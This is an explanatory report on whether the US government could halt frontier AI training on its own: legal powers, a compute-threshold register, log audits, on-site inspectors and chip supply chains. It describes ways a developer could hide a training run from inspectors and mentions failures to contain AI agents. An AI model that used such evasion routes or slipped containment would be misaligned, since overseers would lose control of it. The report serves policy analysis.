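# Could the US government halt frontier AI training on its own, and could its intelligence agencies verify the halt?

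## What would a unilateral halt be, and what must be true for it to work?

In a unilateral halt to frontier AI training, the United States would stop the world's largest AI training runs without the agreement of other states. The idea appeals mostly to people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and who think nobody yet knows how to control it. They usually propose a treaty, but that would need China's agreement and could take years to negotiate, while AI is advancing quickly. The United States might be able to find and stop the runs by itself because they need huge numbers of specialised chips, most of which American companies design.

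On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow development alone. The United States is the country most likely to be an exception.

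### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. The model is a very large collection of numbers, which the run adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet carried out. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. A halt on frontier training would not stop inference, so people could keep using existing models.

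A halt to training would not stop AI progress entirely. David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants a treaty to stop AI, points out in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that a developer can make a model more powerful without training it further, by giving it better tools or setting it to automate research. Running an AI system also takes much less hardware than training one, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, note in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

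Engineers measure the size of a run by counting arithmetic operations. One operation is one FLOP, and the total for a run follows from four quantities:

C = N × P × u × T

Here C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice) and T is the running time in seconds. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Suppose they reach 40% of that speed and run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

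C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025. At the price of about $30,000 per chip that Yudkowsky and Soares give, the chips alone would cost $3 billion. Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents: a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two.

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule forbids or monitors a training run. Governments like the idea of such a rule because C is a single number, but nobody outside a data centre can observe C directly. Outsiders may observe N, since chips take up space and draw power, and perhaps T. Under the formula, a developer who wants the same 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 1,000 days with 10,000 chips, or 27 years with 1,000 chips. So anyone hiding a run of a fixed size must either use many chips, which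 are conspicuous, or take a long time, which gives a spy or a disgruntled employee more chances to expose the project.

### Three kinds of halt

People use "unilateral halt" to mean at least three policies, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

One policy is for Washington to order developers under its jurisdiction to end their frontier runs. It could check on them with inspectors, subpoenas and company records, and foreign intelligence would play little part. The obvious weakness is that companies might move abroad. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, expect that a ban on new American data centres would lead US companies to build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates instead. A training ban that covered only American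 soil would have the same weakness.

Another option is to deprive foreign developers of hardware. Washington would restrict the supply of chips and access to rented computing, and it would not need to know about any particular training run. Only a few firms can fabricate advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes one of the key machines. This gives the United States a lot of influence, although the policy is not strictly unilateral because it relies on the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands. Cutting off new chips also does nothing about the chips a developer already has.

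By far the most demanding policy is to stop a rival state that refuses to halt, and in practice that state would be China. US agencies would have to find a training run in territory where they cannot send inspectors. They would rely on national technical means, which are ways to monitor another state without its permission, such as satellites and intercepted signals. Washington would then have to stop the run by pressure or by force.

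A halt also differs from a slowdown. Many of the people who spoke up in 2026 want "pacing". *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. An argument that the United States can accept the consequences of pacing does not show that it can accept those of a halt.

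### Who wants the United States to act alone?

Hardly anyone campaigns for the United States to stop while everyone else carries on. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents of a pause keep attacking this position: "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" He quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China also signs, and Krueger, who would start with conditional promises from companies and then seek them from the US and China. Yudkowsky's stated goal is "not to have your country unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind".

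MIRI's detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of training while the public keeps its access to current AI applications. An earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), discusses unilateral American control over global AI development. In that scenario, instead of halting, the US government races to build advanced AI before anyone else and then uses its advantage to control the rest. MIRI's researchers rate the risks of war, a permanent bad regime and losing control of the AI as high on this path. They prefer an internationally coordinated halt, which they concede is difficult to implement.

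ControlAI supports a unilateral ban on superintelligence but opposes one on data centres. Leahy and Alfour favour the superintelligence ban because an uncontrollable system threatens the government that hosts it as much as anyone else. They class chips, data centres and current AI models as "precursors" with large military and economic uses, and they call a domestic data centre ban unilateral disarmament. They want international agreements on precursors, with terms that take effect only after enough countries have joined. A rule that stopped American companies from training above a compute threshold would fall somewhere between a superintelligence ban and a data centre ban. Leahy and Alfour also warn that restricting AI development unilaterally would weaken the US, so they would probably object to a low threshold, at least.

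Some people would go further and have any country that takes the danger seriously ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not it expects China to continue. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander, who opposes this view and believes it is spreading, named it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition and defends much of the view, arguing that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks the dispute overlooks a better option, a pause that ends if it fails to get others to pause. Irving has companies in mind, but a government could adopt the same rule, which would limit the harm from guessing wrong about China.

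The most common objection to a unilateral halt is that it hands the lead to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this objection even to a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose plan Leavy was attacking, accepts part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but also holds that not building the technology may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, and then asks which capabilities the United States leads in, by how much, and for how long. Those seem the right questions, and the figures people have put forward give a mixed answer.

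Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China but is only a few months ahead in research. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra computing power speeds research up less than proportionally. If so, American labs could work at a little over half speed and still keep pace. If they stopped frontier research entirely, however, they would lose ground to any competitor that continued, and a lead of a few months would last about that long. The United States could still deploy far more AI than China because it would have more chips, but that AI would soon be outdated. An older estimate by Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*,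 put the ratio of computing power at ten to one and the resulting lead at one or two years. So if Washington stopped American companies and did nothing else, Chinese developers might take over the frontier in somewhere between a few months and two years.

That estimate assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed. *America First*, a Substack essay from the summer of 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. It considers the claim that Chinese labs advance largely by training on the outputs of public American models. If the claim is right, slower American releases would slow the Chinese labs too, with no need for a treaty or satellites. The writer calls this speculation, relies mostly on a handful of social media posts, and acknowledges that Chinese labs have invented important techniques of their own. The effect would also depend on what American companies release and have little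 to do with what they train. They could slow the Chinese labs by keeping new models private while continuing to train them.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper in which RAND, a policy research institute, advises the US government to keep its options open, partly by learning more about computing power at home and abroad and by developing technology to verify agreements. The public would probably accept something stronger. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, but josefely, too, concludes that a slowdown by one country does not work.

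### The argument that Washington could stop everyone

Nearly all of these objections are to a halt in which American companies stop while foreign ones continue. They would be much weaker if the United States could stop the foreign companies too. Nobody appears to have published the full case for this, so the five premises below are a reconstruction from writing in support of treaties, deterrence or American leadership.

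1. A training run that could produce a dangerous model must be very large.
2. Large runs leave traces that outsiders can pick up, such as chip purchases, buildings, heat and electricity use.
3. US agencies can collect those traces, recognise them as training, and do so before the run is over.
4. Once it knows about a run, the US government can stop it, wherever it is.
5. Developers cannot escape by making their runs smaller or by spreading them over many sites.

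If all five premises hold, the United States can halt frontier training without anyone's agreement. How much each premise matters depends on the policy. To stop American companies, the government can replace most of the investigation in premise 3 with a legal duty to report, and premise 4 depends on statutes and courts. Denying hardware to foreign developers avoids the need to identify individual training runs, but it also requires that those developers cannot get enough chips elsewhere. Only stopping a rival state that refuses to halt requires all five premises in full.

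The best support for the first two comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, although they want a treaty. In If Anyone Builds It, they estimate that a cutting-edge model in August 2025 took more than 100,000 chips running for months. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with several hundred thousand of them uses as much as a small city. It needs transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. They also consider a state that hides its data centre inside a mountain, as the US did with its Cheyenne Mountain command complex, and runs it on diesel generators. By their rough calculation, 10,000 chips would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty, enough traffic for neighbours to notice.

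So premise 2 looks fairly secure for runs of that size. Premise 1 is weaker than it first seems, because Yudkowsky and Soares establish that *frontier* runs are large, but the argument needs *dangerous* runs to be large. As algorithms improve, smaller runs can produce equally capable models. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 originally and that an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. Some of that fall presumably reflects cheaper computing, and a small old model may not be a good guide to the newest ones. But even a tenth of that improvement would bring a run that once needed 100,000 chips down to fewer than 2,000, and the trucks would come about every five days. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this,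 which is why they want to stop AI research as well as large training runs.

Premise 3 combines two separate abilities, finding a data centre and knowing what its chips are doing. A data centre that serves millions of users may look much like one that trains a new model when seen from above, and serving users would still be legal under a halt on training. Telling the two apart from outside signs is called workload classification. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that states can find large facilities, but they say that checking how the chips are used requires inspectors to take measurements inside the building, unless manufacturers redesign future chips to allow remote checks. A government that has refused to halt will not let American inspectors in. The published case for easy detection therefore supports the unilateral argument on finding data centres, but for checking how their chips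 are used, it relies on the kind of cooperation that the argument was supposed to do without.

An agency might also know about a facility without knowing how far the project there has got. Some strategists hope that states will deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out how much that depends on watching a rival's progress, and an American halt would depend on it at least as much. The US would have at most the length of the training run to respond, minus the time an agency took to notice it. Krueger thinks that even the months a large run takes today are uncomfortably short for settling a dispute between nuclear powers. If a rival only had to fine-tune an existing model (adjust it with a little further training), the warning time might be days.

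Premise 4 requires different things in the US and abroad. An American company will generally comply with a lawful order, but a foreign government may treat the same demand as a threat. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. It adds that such a world is stable only while states can see each other's projects clearly. In its view, they probably can while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but may not be able to once it needs fewer.

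Premise 5 depends on the same condition. A developer who wants to avoid notice can use better algorithms to reduce the total computation, or keep the total and divide the chips among several sites that exchange updates over a network, which engineers call distributed training. The developer still has to buy and power the same number of chips, so dividing them helps more against satellites than against someone counting chips. But counting can also fail. Krueger agrees that data centres are easy to spot at present, but worries about states that siphon off a few chips from each shipment or build a secret factory.

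Suppose, for illustration, that each of the argument's five premises has an 80% chance of being true. If the premises were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. But they are clearly not independent, since more efficient training would weaken premises 1, 2 and 5 at once. Because the premises tend to be true or false together, the chance that all five hold would be somewhere between 33% and 80%. That chance would also fall over time, as algorithms keep improving and the world's stock of chips keeps growing.

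How reliable the halt must be also depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to ensure that nobody ever builds superintelligence, one undetected run may defeat it, and 80% confidence in each premise is far too low. If the purpose is to gain a few years for safety research, the United States could miss some smaller runs and still get most of what it wanted, provided those runs stayed well behind the frontier.

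## Could Washington order training at home to stop, and check that it had?

No statute now in force clearly lets a president order a company to end a training run, and the government has no routine way to confirm that one has ended. In June 2026 the Trump administration got two leading developers to withdraw or hold back their best models, by ordering one and asking the other, but both companies had already trained those models. Stopping American companies should still be easier than stopping foreign ones, because the government knows where they are, their executives can be imprisoned, and it can send inspectors into their data centres rather than rely on satellites.

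In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the executive branch could track and license AI chips and the creation and release of frontier models without new legislation. Their short answer was no. But a temporary halt covering a handful of companies would need less machinery than a permanent licensing system, so the individual powers are still worth examining.

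### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. It has since widened "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under Title I of the act, the president may make a company fill certain contracts before others and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary. The power to allocate is much stronger than the power to set priorities, and Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use it against training. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or it could order the others to put different work ahead of dangerous frontier models. By the same logic, a president might try to halt training altogether by allocating a company's data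 centres to inference.

So the wording of Title I can be stretched to cover training, but a court might not accept that reading. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used Title I to get more masks and ventilators made. Critics of earlier AI rules argued that the act is about production and cannot support restrictions. Bullock and colleagues find this unconvincing as an objection to safety reporting, since testing is part of any sophisticated manufacturing process. The objection seems much stronger against an order to halt training, because that order would stop production itself.

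*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises a further difficulty. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast power from ambiguous statutory text, and the Supreme Court had recently relied on it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to direct the economy. Rozenshtein, a law professor, was analysing nearly the opposite of a halt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its Claude model without contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A company ordered to halt training would probably comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges can sometimes do that within days, so a halt under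 Title I might last only a week and be followed by a long lawsuit.

The act is more useful for finding out what companies are doing. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden appears to have relied on it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on the training of their largest models, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a model) and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order, but the power remained, so a later president could require the reports again without a new statute, though the requirement could be challenged in court. Earlier surveys under section 705 each covered an industry at one point in time, whereas the AI reports were to continue indefinitely. Bullock and colleagues think this raises real questions of executive overreach, although they regard the public arguments against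 the order as weak.

Section 708 is less coercive. It lets companies make voluntary agreements, with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under those agreements. Bullock and colleagues suggest that laboratories could use it to pause, or to agree on a pace for increasing the size of training runs. The defence would remove one obstacle for companies that want to slow down together but fear prosecution as a cartel, though an agreement would not bind a company that declined to sign it.

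Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives the expiry date as 30 September 2026. It lists section 708 among the few provisions that never lapse, but not section 705 or the allocation power. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a clause extending the act in its August draft of a stopgap spending law, and the law took effect in early September. A separate bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. If Congress let the act lapse, Washington could still approve a voluntary pause but could no longer use the act to demand the records that would show whether companies were complying with the pause.

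### Emergency economic powers

After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act is well suited to cutting a Chinese developer off from American cloud computing, but poorly suited to stopping an American company that trains on its own chips in Texas. To stop that company, the government would have to build its case on foreign investors, customers or suppliers, and it would be seeking a sweeping domestic power under the same statute that failed to support the tariffs.

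An older law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, comes closer to giving the president the power to stop training. As Bullock and colleagues summarise it, a president may seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency, and these might include computers and servers. Such an order would stop training, but unless officials could confine it to particular clusters, it would also cut off everyone who uses the same chips for inference. Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to use this power, and a court might well doubt that a Congress concerned with radio in 1934 had given the president control of every data centre.

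### Export controls and the order of June 2026

The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, quotes the scope as "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

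According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. Addington's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported on 1 July that the controls had been lifted.

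Commerce could move so fast because it can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, using what officials call an "is-informed" letter. It does not have to write a general rule or publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says officials have used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

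The order's legal basis was doubtful. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access and would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The Cato Institute quotes two lawyers who think export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" but poorly suit a model that answers anyone's questions. One Anthropic customer, a company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

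Such a suit might not win, because judges give the government considerable latitude on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label was still in force in June, although some commentators had predicted in March that it would not survive its first court challenge.

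Even if the order was lawful, it concerned access to finished models. An American team that trains a model in an American data centre exports nothing. Export law can still hinder the team, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as an export. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the letter could require licences for foreign employees who develop AI infrastructure. Losing those employees would presumably slow a laboratory down, but the US citizens on its staff could continue the work.

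Export controls would do more good alongside a ban on domestic training, because they would make it harder for a company to move its work abroad. A developer that wanted to continue training there would need to take its model weights with it. A January 2025 rule placed export controls on some model weights, although the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Such a rule generally cannot restrict software that a developer has already published, so anyone abroad could keep building on open-weight models.

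The June episode is good evidence that a large American developer will obey a federal order at once, even if the order's legal basis is in doubt, but weaker evidence that the government can make an order last. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) notes that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. An order that stopped one company's training would be difficult to sustain for the same reason if its rivals kept training, so a halt would have to cover all the leading developers from the first day. Rozenshtein concluded, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it.

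### Review before release

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a classified benchmark determines whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks the developer for up to 30 days with the model before it is released to other trusted partners. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models.

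In practice, companies have found it hard to refuse. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the Anthropic order the preclearance regime that the president had disclaimed, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

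Those who call this a licensing system have a point, but it covers only the release of models. A company could train a much larger model, use it internally and never trigger a review. Theo Bearman of IAPS, an AI policy institute, therefore urged the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps decide which models the system covers, to consider models that developers never intend to release. Models used internally matter most to anyone worried about superintelligence, because companies deploy their most capable models that way first, often long before the public sees them.

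The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covers more of what happens inside the laboratories. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of this requires any company to train less, but an auditor who already had access to a company's systems could start checking a halt much sooner than an agency starting from nothing.

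### What Congress or a court could do

Congress has the clearest authority to order a halt. Frontier training is a large-scale commercial activity, so Congress can regulate it under its power over interstate commerce. A statute that plainly banned training runs above a compute threshold would resolve the major questions problem, and it could also create the inspectors, reporting duties and penalties that existing laws lack.

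A constitutional challenge would probably invoke the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building protections into any licensing law either way. Rozenshtein also considers it unsettled whether a developer's training decisions are protected editorial choices. A compute threshold looks easier to defend than most AI rules because it applies equally to every model above a certain size, regardless of what the model would output.

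The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the powers above, it targets development directly. But a ban on traits is harder to enforce in advance than a limit on the size of training runs, because developers can calculate the size of a run before it starts but often learn what a model can do only by training it. The list of traits may also be too broad. Reason's article on the bill is titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

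Another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, is meant to make the existing review system more accountable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The article suggests officials could keep their tests secret but publish a simple measure of computation or capability, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them. A halt would need a similar public measure, because a company cannot reliably obey a limit it is not allowed to see.

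On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. An injunction could stop training without action by Congress. But a judge seems unlikely to grant one, because that would mean deciding that developing a dangerous technology is itself an unfair business practice, and then taking charge of a national industry on that basis. The suit may achieve more by forcing the companies to hand over internal documents.

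### The NSA's request to pause

The government has already asked for a halt to one line of research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two days later Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA was disputing such accounts. Both reports could be accurate, since an agency could ask for a pause in codebreaking research and still believe that it was not slowing AI in general.

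A request to pause gives officials no particular way to find out whether companies complied, though they may well know more about what the companies did than VandeHei's sources revealed. To verify the pause, they would have needed an agreed line between codebreaking and ordinary mathematics, a list of the projects that crossed it, and records from the companies' computers showing that those projects had stopped. They would also have needed a penalty for any company that secretly continued. Without these, each laboratory had to trust that its competitors were pausing too.

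VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If so, Washington has more influence over the laboratories than its published rules suggest. But outsiders cannot tell how often companies comply, and neither Congress nor a foreign government could rely on a halt imposed this way.

A halt on large training runs would be easier to check than the encryption pause, because a frontier run occupies a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months. Research on a mathematical problem can go unnoticed among millions of other queries to a finished model.

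### Checking that training has stopped

An inspector would first need a register of every large cluster, meaning a group of chips linked closely enough to train one model. The register should list each cluster's owner, its site, the number and type of its chips, and whoever rents them. The 2023 executive order included an early version, which called for reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

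That cut-off would be too high for a halt. Suppose Congress forbade training runs above 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an unregistered cluster of 50,000 H100s could finish such a run in about two months. To make sure that no unregistered cluster could do so within a year, the register would have to include every cluster with more than

N = C / (P × u × T) = 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000) ≈ 8,000 chips.

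This rearranges the earlier formula for the size of a run to give the number of chips. A company might also combine several smaller clusters, so the register should total all the chips each company owns or rents. The threshold would have to fall as chips and algorithms improved.

The next step is to find out what the registered chips are doing. Large clusters run scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs and records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. With access to these logs, an inspector could try to account for every chip-hour, much as in a financial audit. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation. A company with a million H100-equivalents has nearly 8.8 billion chip-hours available each year, so the forbidden run would use less than 1% of the total. An audit that left 2% of the time unexplained would leave room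 for two such runs.

The main reason to keep inspectors on site is that a dishonest company could mislabel a training job or edit the logs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and an AI inspectorate could do the same at the largest data centres. Its staff could count racks, trace the cables that join them, and check machines at random to see whether the job running on them matched the log. They could also rerun a small sample of the recorded work and compare results. Companies would object, with some reason, that the inspectors would be close to extremely valuable secrets. The government would have to vet the inspectors carefully and deny them access to the model weights.

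Electricity bills provide a check that the company does not control. Busy chips draw far more power than idle ones, so a cluster logged as idle should not be drawing close to its maximum power. Utility records can also help find unregistered chips. But total consumption would not show whether a busy cluster was training a model or serving customers.

Employees may be the best protection against a conspiracy by management. A frontier run needs engineers to prepare the data, keep the hardware working and watch the model's progress, and it would be hard to hide from all of them what they were building. The law could cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a forbidden run, protect them from dismissal, and pay those who do report one. The Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects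 in large cases. 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that many would be sympathetic witnesses. After recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has called for related measures, including mandatory incident reports and more visibility into what companies deploy internally, arguing that voluntary reports have proved insufficient.

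With all of this in place, an American company would find it very difficult to complete a conventional frontier run in secret. Training work done on inference hardware would be harder to detect. Companies often use the same chips for training and for serving customers, and modern training itself involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation may go into producing the attempts. A company could produce and score them on chips it had declared for inference, then adjust the model in a series of runs that each stayed below the threshold.

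A workable rule would count all the computation that goes into a new model, including the generation of its training data, and add up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could compare an inference cluster's output with customer traffic and billing, and ask the operator to explain any output that didn't go to customers. They could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights in use, which would change if anyone trained the model further. Regulators could limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, because serving a model usually needs fast links only within fairly small groups, while a large training run constantly moves data among thousands of chips.

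Each of these checks has a gap. Companies have ordinary reasons to store and score a model's outputs, such as testing its quality, and inspectors who fingerprint one copy of a model learn nothing about copies elsewhere. A company that used its existing models to automate AI research, the loophole Krueger pointed out, would be running only inference. Congress would have to decide whether to restrict internal research use as well. If it did, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work, the same difficulty officials faced with encryption.

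## How much foreign training depends on American chips and cloud services?

The US government can forbid American companies to sell or rent chips to foreign developers, even in countries such as China where it cannot inspect data centres. Chinese AI models are "trained overwhelmingly on American chips", according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank IFP. Developers in Europe or the Gulf have even fewer alternatives, since hardly any companies outside the United States and China design AI chips for large-scale production.

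However, a cutoff would leave developers with the chips they already own, and China has enough for a training run as large as any in 2025.

### Who controls the supply chain?

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the world's AI chips. The US government can restrict their sales on its own. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has controlled exports of the most powerful chips to China. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend series.

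Nvidia has no factories, so TSMC in Taiwan fabricates its chips, printing the circuits onto silicon. The United States also claims legal authority to restrict this production on its own. Its foreign direct product rule covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, and advanced chip factories rely on American machines and design software. But enforcement depends on Taiwanese companies and officials noticing when a customer is buying for someone else, and they have not always noticed. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

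The next step is packaging, which joins the processor to its memory through thousands of very fine wires. TSMC does most of this work for the leading American designs, so the US government again needs Taiwan's cooperation.

The memory is a specialised type called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor, because an AI chip would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The US extended its export controls to HBM in December 2024, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

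Lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, are the part of the supply chain over which the United States has the least direct control. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced type, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make older machines, which China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses to print each layer in several passes, a slow and expensive process. Epoch AI expects this method to keep SMIC's chips at roughly half the density of TSMC's best until at least the end of the decade. The Netherlands and Japan could tighten the limit by refusing to service machines that China already has. Washington could press them to do so, partly because ASML needs American components, but both countries would lose a lot of business.

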